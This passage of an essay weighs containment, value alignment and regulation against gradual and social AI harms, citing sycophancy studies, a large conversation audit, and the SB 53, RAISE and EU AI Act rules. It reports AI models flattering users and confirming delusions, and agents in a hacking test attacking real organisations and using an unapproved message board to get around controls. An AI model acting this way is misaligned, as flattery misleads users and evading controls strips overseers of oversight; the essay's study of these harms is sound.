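If one user in a hundred changed a decision each week because of an answer, that would be 12 million people. A slight lean in the answers towards one kind of investment or one view of a political dispute could have a large effect on society, yet a monitor that examined one conversation at a time might not detect it. Limiting permitted actions wouldn't help much either, because the product's purpose is to give advice.

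Companies also give AI agents access to email, calendars, customer records and finance systems, according to ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*. Evgeny Zaretskov, a security executive, told the magazine that a company remains accountable because it chose the system, connected it and decided how much authority to give it. That rule is sensible for a single mistake, but it doesn't cover thousands of companies each making a reasonable decision to hand over a little more work, which is how gradual disempowerment would proceed.

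Suppose a bank uses an agent to assess loans. The agent sees only the files it needs, the bank logs every action, and a manager can switch it off immediately. Over ten years the bank stops training loan officers, until nobody there can judge a difficult application without the agent. Containment has worked perfectly throughout, and the manager can still switch the agent off, but doing so would leave the bank unable to assess difficult applications.

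Good containment might even speed up this process, because companies hand over more work to systems they trust. The banks' reaction to the Hugging Face attack hints at this. One source told Reuters that the attack had a chilling effect on the banks' adoption of the latest models, and adoption will probably pick up again if tighter controls restore their confidence. Preventing sudden accidents therefore does not automatically reduce slow dependence, though that is no reason to leave agents uncontrolled.

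The early writers feared that people could not recall an escaped machine. A widely used system can also be hard to withdraw, even if it never escapes. OpenAI could technically switch ChatGPT off today, but hundreds of millions of people would object, businesses would lose tools they depend on, and many users would move to a rival within hours.

### Slower release, restricted access and reserved decisions

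Containment in Suleyman's sense is more useful here because it concerns how far a technology spreads and what people use it for. One method is staged release, in which a developer gives a system to a small group first and widens access if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI did this with its language model GPT-2 in 2019. It published a small version in February, watched for misuse, and published the full model in November.

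Staged release works best for catching harms that appear quickly and in individual cases. If a fault seriously harms one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 people has only about a 10% chance of revealing it, while a trial with 100,000 will almost certainly do so. But some harms depend on scale. A trial with 100,000 people cannot show what happens to a profession when most of its employers adopt the same system, or to public debate when a billion people consult the same few models. Those effects become visible only long after the last stage of the release.

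A developer can also withhold dangerous functions from most users, either permanently or once a model crosses a capability threshold. In April, Anthropic said it would not release its Mythos model to the public because of concerns about hacking, Gizmodo reports. The company's publicly available models have filters that block prohibited hacking, and approved testers use versions with weaker filters or none.

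Restricting access is a reasonable defence when a few people could do great damage with a rare ability. It works only for a limited time because, as Kapoor and Narayanan object, comparable models soon become widely available. It also does not guard against incidents like those of 2026, when the agents that attacked real organisations were run by developers and official testers, who are meant to have access. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify that a test environment is sealed, state explicitly what an agent may not do, and monitor each run as it happens. Restricting access helps even less against gradual harm, which can come from functions nobody would think of restricting, such as drafting letters or summarising reports.

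Reserving some decisions for people comes closest to addressing gradual harm. A law or company policy might let an AI system recommend a prison sentence, a benefit cut or a military strike but require a person to decide. Luuk proposes that developers keep models in an advisory role by default and require explicit approval before the models act. Such a step worked in AISI's case, where a person who was free to say no rejected the malicious code. Requiring a person's approval also keeps institutions partly dependent on people, and Kulveit and colleagues think that dependence protects the public.

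The signature is a weak safeguard if the person signing has no time to think. An official who must approve 600 decisions in an eight-hour day has 48 seconds for each. Anthropic ran into this problem despite having strong reasons to be careful. By the spring, it was creating training environments faster than its systems could vet them. Its automated monitors flagged some as faulty, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so the flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

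Reserving a decision for people therefore requires limiting how many cases each person handles and ensuring that they could reach the decision without AI. Both cost money, and the second requires an institution to keep training people for work that AI could do more cheaply. A bank that did this alone would have higher costs than its competitors, so the practice is unlikely to last unless they have to do the same.

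## Which gradual and social harms value alignment reaches

Unlike containment, value alignment changes a chatbot's answers. If a slight bias in those answers can change millions of decisions a week, then training that removes the bias does good on the same scale, whether or not any AI ever escapes human control. This makes alignment a promising place to look for safety work that also reduces gradual harms.

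### A problem to solve in advance

In 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener imagined people starting a machine that worked too fast for them to see what it was doing and interrupt it in time. He wrote that they should make sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Later writers on superintelligence added that a machine like the paperclip maximiser would resist having its objective rewritten, so people would have to get the objective right before the takeoff.

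Some organisations still see alignment as a problem that can be solved once and for all. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest in the field, wants all AI development to stop until somebody solves it. Großmann (2026) quotes this position in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* and objects that no permanent solution is possible.

AI companies release models before alignment is fully solved, see what goes wrong and train the next version differently. This would be reckless if a flawed model could stop its makers from replacing it. The approach works much better for harms that build up slowly, because those usually leave time for another attempt.

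### How training changes a model's conduct

Pretraining teaches a language model to continue text, and a model that has learned only this may continue an insult as readily as a helpful answer. Developers then turn to human feedback. From people's choices between pairs of answers, they train a second model, the preference model, to predict which answer a person will choose. It gives every answer a score. If answer A scores r_A and answer B scores r_B, the predicted chance that someone prefers A is usually

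1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give A an even chance, a one-point lead gives it a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it an 88% chance. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

This last step can turn a slight preference into a fixed habit. Suppose people choose a flattering answer over a plain one 55% of the time. The flattering answer then scores about 0.2 points higher. If nothing else in the training counts against flattery, the best-scoring model flatters every time, even though people chose the plain answer 45% of the time.

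Developers also write down how they want models to behave. In an early version of this method, Anthropic had a model criticise and revise its own answers using written principles, and then had a model use the same principles to choose the better of two answers. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) notes that training now often includes material generated from such documents, but that human feedback still plays a central role.

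Written principles can cover much more than takeover. Anthropic asks Claude, in the constitution it published in January 2026, to avoid flattery and to avoid encouraging reliance that isn't in a person's real interest. It also wants Claude to refuse to be one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed. If that worked, it would restore some of the protection that Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose when machines replace officials and soldiers. But the refusals would follow rules that a private company wrote and could change.

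### Whose wishes the system follows

"Aligned" can mean several things, depending on whom the system is aligned with. A subscription company might instruct its chatbot to talk customers out of cancelling. A customer then asks how to cancel because the payments are pushing her into debt. If the chatbot stalls her, it is well aligned with the company but badly aligned with her. Other people have a stake too, since competition works poorly when customers cannot leave.

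The company that trained the model can settle some of these conflicts in advance. Anthropic's constitution, for example, lets a business restrict what Claude does for its customers but doesn't let the business use Claude against them.

A single user can also want incompatible things. After a quarrel, a man may want to hear that he was right, although he would be better off apologising. Großmann, following the philosopher Iason Gabriel, lists instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values as different targets for alignment. Human feedback mostly captures the preferences people have when they read an answer, which are easy to collect but a poor guide to whether the man should apologise.

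### What flattery does to people

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and users soon complained that it praised almost anything they told it. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It later explained that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had, together with other changes, weakened the part of the training that held sycophancy in check. Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests had found no problem, and trial users had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

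*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured how common sycophancy was in AI models and how it affected people. The researchers gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. For every post, other Reddit users had voted that the writer was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

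They then ran two experiments. In one, participants read about an invented conflict and an AI answer that either flattered the person in the story or agreed with the Reddit vote. In the other, participants recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a model over eight rounds. Some talked to a flattering model, which endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do, and the rest talked to a more critical one. The table compares people who received flattery with people who did not.

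| Effect of flattery | Invented conflict (804 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they (or the person in the story) were right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rating of the answers' quality | 9% higher | 9% higher |

The flattering model mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, which may explain part of the effect. The effect held after the researchers controlled for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI, so it does not seem limited to unusually gullible people.

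The experiments measured what people said they would do, but did not check whether they apologised. Cheng and colleagues also found that people trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again, though "dependence", the term in the paper's title, is a strong word for this. Because both groups used AI, the experiments cannot show whether people would have done better without it. They do show that the way developers set up a model can change how its users judge a quarrel, which is the evidence required for a claim of spillover.

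Worryingly, people gave higher ratings to the answers that made them less willing to repair a relationship, and developers use ratings like these in training. A company that aims only to satisfy users could therefore make its model worse for them while every measure it tracks improves.

### What 1.5 million conversations contained

Sharma and colleagues looked for harm in ordinary use by examining 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. They used software to grade and summarise the conversations so that researchers did not have to read private chats. A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the rest, from "none" to "severe", on whether each could lead someone to form false beliefs, hand their moral judgments to the AI, or let it take over decisions that depended on their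 values.

The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Usually the model had agreed with something the user already believed rather than inventing a falsehood. In one group of conversations, it confirmed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were conspiring against the user. In another, it wrote people's romantic messages word for word and told them how many hours to wait before sending the next one. Some people later regretted sending messages the model had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me".

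The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk, compared with under 1% of those about software, which made up around 40% of use. The researchers also found signs that harm had already happened, with 0.048% of all conversations showing someone adopting a distorted belief and 0.018% showing someone acting against their own values. Both figures are probably too low, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never go back to tell it.

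Even rare failures matter when a service has many users. At Claude's rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of false beliefs. But the study had no comparison group, so we don't know how many of those users, if any, would have found the same encouragement from a friend or an online forum.

Several of the researchers worked at Anthropic, and they used an Anthropic model to grade an Anthropic product. They compared its grades with those of human raters, and over 95% were within one level, but that is a generous standard on a four-level scale. If a person graded a conversation "mild", the model's grade could be "none", "mild" or "moderate" and still meet this standard.

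As in the experiments on flattery, users tended to like what was bad for them, giving more thumbs-up ratings than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model that developers had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes chose the riskier answer. Stating the right aims is evidently not enough if the feedback rewards something else.

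Two of the study's researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The study suggests how the individual harms might connect to the social one. Before AI replaces people at work, people who use AI assistants will probably outcompete people who don't. If these users merely pass on their assistants' judgments, important work could drift away from human values while people still hold all the jobs.

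### Can developers reduce these harms?

OpenAI has reported large improvements since it withdrew the GPT-4o update. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it said sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% on questions designed to provoke them. In October it said a further update, made with advice from mental health experts, had cut unsatisfactory replies by 65% to 80% in conversations about psychosis, self-harm and emotional reliance on the chatbot.

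These are the company's own figures, and they measure what the model wrote rather than how it affected users. A stronger test would give the old model to one group of users and the new model to a similar group, then compare their relationships and decisions some months later. Progress may also be uneven. In the feedback that Claude's users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025, Sharma and colleagues found that a growing share of conversations carried at least a moderate risk. They could not tell whether this was because the models had changed or because different people were choosing to send feedback.

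Still, a fall of that size in a year is hard to reconcile with the claim that alignment does nothing about social harm. Sycophancy is a gradual and very widespread harm, and the methods that reduce it are the ones Evans and colleagues describe as unfit for a world of many agents.

The same studies leave out some important harms. Sharma and colleagues count the loss of a skill as disempowerment only if a person needs the skill to see the world accurately or act on their values. In their view, someone who uses satellite navigation and forgets how to steer by the stars loses nothing that matters. That is reasonable for an individual, but the bank that stopped training loan officers might have thousands of individually harmless conversations on record, none of which would show how dependent it had become.

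### A hundred firms with faithful advisers

Perfectly obedient AI would not prevent every harm. Suppose 100 firms are deciding whether to automate their work. Each firm that automates gains 3 but also causes a cost of 5, perhaps because the workers it dismisses can no longer afford what the firms sell. All 100 firms share that cost equally. Each owner asks for advice from an AI that aims only to maximize that owner's profits.

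A firm that automates gains 3 and bears only a hundredth of the cost it causes, or 0.05, for a net gain of 2.95. It gains this much whatever the other 99 firms do, because their decisions cost it the same amount whether or not it automates. Every AI therefore recommends automation. If every owner follows the advice, each firm ends up with 3 − (100 × 0.05) = −2.

| Firms that automate | Result for each firm that automates | Result for each firm that does not |
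|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.95 | −0.05 |
| 30 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 60 | 0 | −3 |
| 99 | −1.95 | −4.95 |
| 100 | −2 | No such firm |

Each firm that automates, starting with the first, makes the group worse off by 2. But automating firms make money until 60 of them have automated, so for a long time the owners would see no sign of a problem in their accounts.

None of the AIs has misunderstood or deceived its owner, and better advice wouldn't help. An owner who knew in advance that everyone would end at −2 would still automate, because holding out alone would leave their firm at −4.95.

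An AI that cared about all 100 firms would recommend against automation, since it would count the whole cost of 5. But if the other firms had more obedient AIs and automated, its owner would lose 4.95 and have a strong reason to switch to another supplier. Alignment with society therefore helps here only if nearly all developers provide it. A government could get the same result without retraining any AI by charging each firm 3 for automating. The gain of 2.95 would become a loss of 0.05, so even the most selfish adviser would recommend keeping the staff.

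The conclusion depends on the numbers. If automation caused a shared cost of 2 instead of 5, each firm would end up with 1 when all of them automated, and the obedient AIs would have made everyone richer. The harm occurs when an action costs the group more than it earns the person who takes it, and that person bears too little of the cost to be deterred. Research on AI models cannot determine whether AI adoption is like this, because the answer depends on the economy.

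### Why alignment does not add up

Großmann argues that alignment "does not compose", meaning that a group of aligned systems need not be an aligned group. Developers who want a safe group have to test it as a whole, and even then it may cause harm once it operates among competing companies, overstretched public offices or people who change their behaviour in response to it.

One of his examples is software that predicts where crime will occur. Police go where the software sends them and record more crime there because more officers are looking. The new records then lead the software to send even more police there. This can happen even if every record is accurate. Another example is a public office that accepts written comments on planned rules. The office may cope when a comment takes an evening to write, but fail when AI lets anyone submit hundreds. This can happen even if a model never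 does more than help one person write one comment, which is perfectly acceptable.

Großmann also describes an experiment with models trained to follow Claude's constitution. Teams of these models met business goals more effectively than single models did, but their solutions followed the constitution's ethical principles less well. He concedes that neither this experiment nor the others he cites shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The example of the 100 firms is useful here because the harm occurs even though the example assumes perfect obedience.

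His title goes further than this argument supports, because alignment can do a lot of good without guaranteeing safety. How much good it does depends on how the harm arises. When a chatbot encourages a user's delusion, most of the damage occurs in that conversation, so if developers fix half of such conversations, they remove about half of the total damage. But the firms' losses come from how their decisions interact, so making each adviser more faithful removes none of those losses.

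Some harms are both gradual and social. Großmann warns that widespread use of AI may change the values that people want it to respect. A model could match its users' values every day for 20 years and still help lead them to values they would once have rejected. Comparing one day's answers with users' values on that day would not reveal the change.

### Would solving alignment be enough?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson argues that most convincing versions of the gradual scenario depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding too much power. He can imagine all of humanity losing control even after the technical problem of alignment is solved, but he guesses that this is ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He wrote the notes after a couple of days with the paper and calls them "very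 rough", so the figure of ten is best read as "much less likely".

Davidson expects people to keep owning most wealth even if nobody earns wages, because AI could invest it for them. Machines might write most books and songs, but people would still be the ones paying for them. Political and business leaders could ask a truthful, superintelligent assistant whether they were about to lose control. They would want to know, and they would be few enough to agree on a response.

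In a reply to Davidson's post, Jan Kulveit, first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected that "solving alignment" needs a clearer meaning. If it means AI does what humanity would want on careful reflection, he agrees that the scenario depends on misalignment. But if it means AI "does what the developer wants and approves" and handles conflicts tolerably well, he thinks people could lose control without any misalignment.

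Davidson and Kulveit disagree about more than the definition of alignment. Davidson answered that he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI even under Kulveit's modest definition. But his argument about assistants requires more than that definition provides. An AI that does what its developer approves of might stay silent about a danger the developer would rather not discuss. To warn a leader in time, it would have to be truthful about distant and unwelcome consequences and serve the leader's long-term interests. Kulveit's argument works even if AI is merely obedient.

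It also helps to define "solved" before asking what solving alignment would achieve. Großmann warns that almost any bad result can be called misalignment afterwards, on the grounds that nobody intended it. If an aligned AI is defined as one that never contributes to disempowerment, then alignment prevents disempowerment by definition, but engineers learn nothing from this about what to build.

### Who would the government's AI obey?

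Kulveit's deeper objection is that institutions would direct the most important systems, rather than the people who nominally lead those institutions. His example is Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Its medieval predecessors collected money that the king could largely control and spend. Its staff still work in the king's name, but he now has almost no say in what they collect or how the government uses it.

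An AI that served the American government could raise the same problem. If it served the state as an institution, officials might end up signing whatever it produced. If it served the president personally, the country would be moving toward dictatorship, which Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to fight.

Another commenter on Davidson's post pointed out that English kings did not lose power quietly. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I, and James II lost his throne in a revolution. On this reading, the history looks more like a takeover than a gradual loss of control, and it suggests that powerful people notice when somebody is displacing them. Kulveit's example still shows that a title can outlast its power, but it is weaker evidence that the holder will fail to notice the loss.

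### Would people listen to an honest adviser?

An honest AI adviser can help people only if they choose to use it. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues trusted the flattering model more than the critical one, which is a bad sign for any plan that relies on AI to deliver unwelcome news.

Davidson develops this objection to his own view. Developers might know how to make truthful AI but sell something more flattering, because customers prefer it and an honest model might embarrass the company. Governments might want AI that justifies their policies. The few people who kept using honest models could warn everyone else, but others might take the warnings as political attacks. Davidson found this story more convincing than he had expected. He still doubts that it is a large risk, because customers will need accurate answers wherever they can check them, and honesty might spread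 from there to other subjects. A company's own staff would also have good reasons to want the truth.

The evidence on flattery casts doubt on the first part of this reply. Programmers soon discover that a coding assistant has flattered them, because the program doesn't run. A man has no comparable test when a chatbot assures him that he was right about his sister. Advice about a government's distant future is closer to the second case, because nobody can check it for decades.

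Greenblatt (2025), in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, proposes that governments require AI developers to give outside firms deep access to their models. Those firms could adapt the models to serve different users' interests, so people would not have to rely on what the developer chose to sell. This would make honest AI advisers easier to obtain, but it would also let firms compete to supply the most agreeable one. Users would therefore have to value honesty enough to pay for it.

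Even people who heard and believed an honest warning would have to act on it together. Davidson thinks that would be fairly easy for a small number of leaders who deal with one another repeatedly. The automation example partly supports him. Even with only two firms, each would be tempted to automate, because it would bear only half of the cost it caused, or 2.5, and would gain 0.5 overall. But if they agreed not to automate, a firm that cheated would gain 0.5 once and then lose 2 in every later round after the other retaliated, so both would do better to keep the agreement.

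The agreement works only if each side can tell whether the other has cheated. In his own account of how coordination might fail, Davidson imagines two countries whose AI systems try to negotiate. To be sure that the second country's AI would keep a promise, the first country's AI would have to inspect its code and training data. The second country would refuse, for fear that the first country's AI might pass its secrets home.

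## Which harms AI regulation covers

A law can change incentives that alignment does not. For example, a charge for automating would have changed the incentives of the 100 firms. But a law reduces only the harms it covers, and AI laws differ widely in what they cover. Some apply to models based on how much computation was used to train them. Others apply to anyone who uses AI for a particular purpose, such as dismissing workers, regardless of the model's size.

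### What a compute threshold measures

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply to a model. Developers can estimate the amount before training starts:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to improve the prediction.

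The EU AI Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training uses more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must then evaluate it, assess and reduce its "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect it from theft. At six operations per parameter per token, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens uses 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. With 120 billion parameters and the same text, the total is 1.08 × 10^25, so these duties apply.

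The American threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. It first appeared in a 2023 executive order, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025, but California and New York have since put the same threshold into law. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach it.

The formula doesn't include how many people use a model or what they use it for. The model with 120 billion parameters would cross the European threshold even if its only users were 200 engineers checking bridge designs, while the model with 100 billion parameters would stay below it even if a companionship app offered it to 50 million teenagers.

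### A crude first filter

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, objected that nobody had justified either the American or the European threshold. When she wrote, no model in use met the American threshold, and only a handful would have met the European one. She concluded that lawmakers were more concerned with unforeseen dangers from larger models than with the models people already used. Her reading supports the critics' claim that regulators were preparing for an event that had not happened. Larger models tend to produce more toxic text and leak more of their training data, but she noted that both problems also appear in models far below either threshold.

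She also pointed out that small models often beat much larger ones. In one of her examples, Aya 23 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms BLOOM, a 2022 model with 176 billion. This may be weaker evidence than it looks, because a small model can use as much training compute as a large one. BLOOM trained on only about 366 billion tokens, which took roughly 3.9 × 10^23 operations. A model with 8 billion parameters would use just as many if it trained on about 8 trillion tokens. Her comparison of Falcon 180B with Meta's Llama 3 8B is more convincing, because Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon with about a fifth of the compute.

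Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, accept that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. More compute usually improves a model's predictions, better predictions usually bring more ability, and more ability usually brings more risk, but each of these correlations is imperfect. If each correlation were 0.8, for example, and nothing else connected compute to risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5.

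Supporters of compute thresholds defend them as a first filter. A regulator uses the threshold to choose which models to examine, then tests those models' abilities to decide what their developers must do. America's Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks whether a pollutant exceeds a set concentration before it pays for a full study. Compute works as a filter because developers can calculate it early, outsiders can verify it, and a company cannot easily reduce it without making the model worse. The threshold also spares small firms, which cannot afford to train models that large. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million.

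A compute threshold still has to catch the dangerous models, and this has become harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes several ways around a threshold. One is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a large model's answers. Training a model with 20 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes 2.4 × 10^23 operations, about a fortieth of the EU threshold. The EU also counts the computation used to produce synthetic training text, but the total may still fall below the threshold. A large model with a trillion parameters would need about 4 × 10^24 operations to write those 2 trillion tokens, which would bring the total to less than half the threshold.

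Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to new tasks, can also add a lot of ability, and it usually takes less than 1% of the original training compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can raise performance as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would. On those figures, the model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations could perform like one trained with between 4.5 × 10^25 and 1.8 × 10^26, and at the upper end it would match models above the American threshold.

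A model can also do better without more training if it gets more computing power while it answers. If it solves a certain kind of problem one time in ten, and a computer can check the solutions, it has an 88% chance of finding a working one in 20 tries. According to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the extra computing power could make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it. Including this computation in the threshold would be difficult because the total would depend on how each customer used the model. But the gains have limits. A model at the level of GPT-4 could probably not make good use of 100,000 times its normal computing power.

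A fixed compute threshold also covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models trained with more than 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 with more than 10^26. A regulator could therefore spend much of its time on models that are no longer remarkable and still miss a capable one below the threshold.

Hooker would replace the fixed compute threshold with one that adjusts to each year's models, and combine compute with other measures in an index of risk. Her plan would keep the law up to date, but developers might not know whether it covered them until they saw what their competitors had released. California lawmakers wanted to avoid that problem, so state officials reviewing the threshold must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply to them.

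Heim and Koessler reject the number of users as a first filter because nobody knows it before release. This matters most when harm could come quickly, and much less when harm is gradual. A model that slowly weakens people's judgment does little damage in its first week, so regulators could wait until it had, say, 10 million users and then require its developer to study the effects. The EU already does something similar with social media and search engines. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks they create, regardless of how much computation went into building them.

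### Fifty deaths in a single incident

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

The wording of the law appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from an archive of AI legislation. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The model must also do at least one of these things:

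- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides over a year, in 60 separate conversations, the number of deaths would exceed the legal threshold. They still would not count, because they did not arise from a single incident and harmful advice is not on the list of conduct. A billion dollars in lost wages would not count either, because lost wages are hard to describe as property damage and would result from decisions by thousands of employers. In Kasirzadeh's story of 2040, the cyberattack on three continents would qualify, but the preceding years of fraud, surveillance and lost trust would not.

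Even the July attack on Hugging Face may not have met the definition. It was a cyberattack, but Amodei said it hurt nobody and did little economic damage. SB 53 separately requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The duty does not apply to deception in a test designed to provoke it. The agents were in a hacking test when they used an unapproved message board, so lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the duty applied.

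From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to update the definitions of frontier models and their developers. This review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk, so it could bring more companies under the law but would not add gradual harms.

New York has adopted almost the same definition. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the state's own bill with a nearly word-for-word copy of SB 53, and legislators then negotiated some stronger provisions. The New York State Senate's rewritten *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also creates an oversight office funded by the developers. The act does not count a fall in share value as property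 damage, so losses from a stock market crash would not qualify.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The new office may recommend changes to any part of the law in its yearly reports, so New York can widen its definition more easily than California can.

The charge that regulators prepared for the wrong event is strongest against these two laws, because both concern one model and one sudden disaster. But a terrorist who used today's AI to make a biological weapon could cause such a disaster without a takeoff, and so could a badly supervised hacking agent.

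The laws would also do little to stop a takeoff. In MacAskill's compressed decade, technology advances about ten times as fast as usual, so five months of ordinary progress would happen within California's 15-day deadline for reporting an incident. Developers must report within 24 hours if an incident puts lives in immediate danger, but neither law gives officials the power to stop a dangerous training run. Lawmakers in both states mainly wanted to know more about what developers were doing.

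### The wider European definition

The European Commission's *Article 3*, which gives the definitions in the AI Act, defines a systemic risk as one that has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the reach of AI models or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". The harm must also be able to spread widely through the companies that build on the models. The definition doesn't set a minimum death toll or require the harm to come from a single incident, so it could cover a slow loss of public trust or a decline in people's mental health.

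The same definition could exclude much of this, because the risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which means abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Suppose that 300 million people use a three-year-old model that flatters them. Flattery does not require advanced abilities, and the model falls further behind every time a company releases a better one. The model's influence on society might grow even as the case for classifying it as a systemic risk weakened.

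The Commission can partly avoid this problem by designating a model. Designation does not depend on the compute threshold, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. *Article 51* of the act allows it for a model with "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those of the most advanced ones. The criteria in *Recital 111* include the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. Under an annex to the act, a model has a high impact through its reach if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use it.

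In a study for the Commission's research service, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) propose a way to measure a model's reach, which they define as the number of people who interact with it directly. They argue that a model's bias can become a systemic risk when many people use the model, even if its abilities are far behind those of frontier models.

The study's measure would miss people whom a model affects indirectly. If 20 employees at a benefits office used a model to assess 100,000 claims, the measure would miss the claimants, who never interact with the model. The study also does not represent the Commission's official position, but it gives regulators a practical way to apply the law to gradual harm without waiting for a more powerful model.

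| Harm | Catastrophic risk in California and New York | Systemic risk in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| An unsupervised agent's cyberattack does $2 billion of damage to property | Yes | Yes, if advanced abilities made it possible |
| A popular model gives millions of people slightly biased answers | No | Possibly, especially if the Commission designates the model |
| A chatbot encourages delusions in one user at a time | No | Possibly, as a harm to public health |
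| Thousands of firms replace workers with many different models | No | Hard to attribute to any one model |

The last row shows a limit that a broader definition would not remove. These duties require each developer to assess what its own model might do. If ten companies each supply a tenth of the AI systems that replace a profession, each can truthfully report that its own model had a modest effect.

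### Laws that apply to a use

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) connects the two ways of regulating AI to a disagreement about what intelligence is. People who see it as a single general capacity tend to worry about superintelligence and want to regulate general ability. People who see it as many abilities, each suited to its setting, tend to want different rules for hospitals, schools and courts. The paper gives the EU AI Act as an example of the second approach.

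That describes most of the act but leaves out its rules for the largest models. European lawmakers used both approaches, which doesn't require settling what intelligence is. Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, also say that most AI rules should not depend on compute. An unfair hiring program harms applicants whatever its size, and a small model can violate someone's privacy.

Several EU bans on particular uses of AI have applied since February 2025. Companies may not use AI to manipulate or deceive people in ways that seriously impair their ability to make an informed decision and are likely to cause them significant harm. They also may not exploit someone's age, disability or poverty in a similar way. The law covers systems that have this effect even if nobody designed them to, and one of its recitals includes harm that accumulates over time. Social scoring is illegal if it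 leads to bad treatment that is unjustified or that occurs in an unrelated part of life. For example, a city could not refuse someone a housing permit because software had rated his friendships and online posts as antisocial.

These bans address gradual and social harms directly, though proving a violation may be hard. To punish a company for a flattering chatbot, a regulator would have to show that the flattery was a manipulative technique and that it significantly harmed people. But the penalties are much heavier than those in the American laws. The EU can fine a company up to 7% of its worldwide annual revenue for a prohibited practice. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it.

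The EU's most detailed rules do not apply yet. They cover "high-risk" uses such as hiring, dismissal, credit scoring, school admissions and public benefits. Companies that sell these systems will have to test them, keep records and make human oversight possible, and the organisations that use them will have to assign that oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it. The delayed rules include some of the protections most relevant to gradual disempowerment.

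The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives practical reasons for postponing these duties: the technical standards were late, national authorities were not ready, and the burden on companies was heavier than expected. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* records that the Commission did not publish even draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk until May 2026. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for most of these uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

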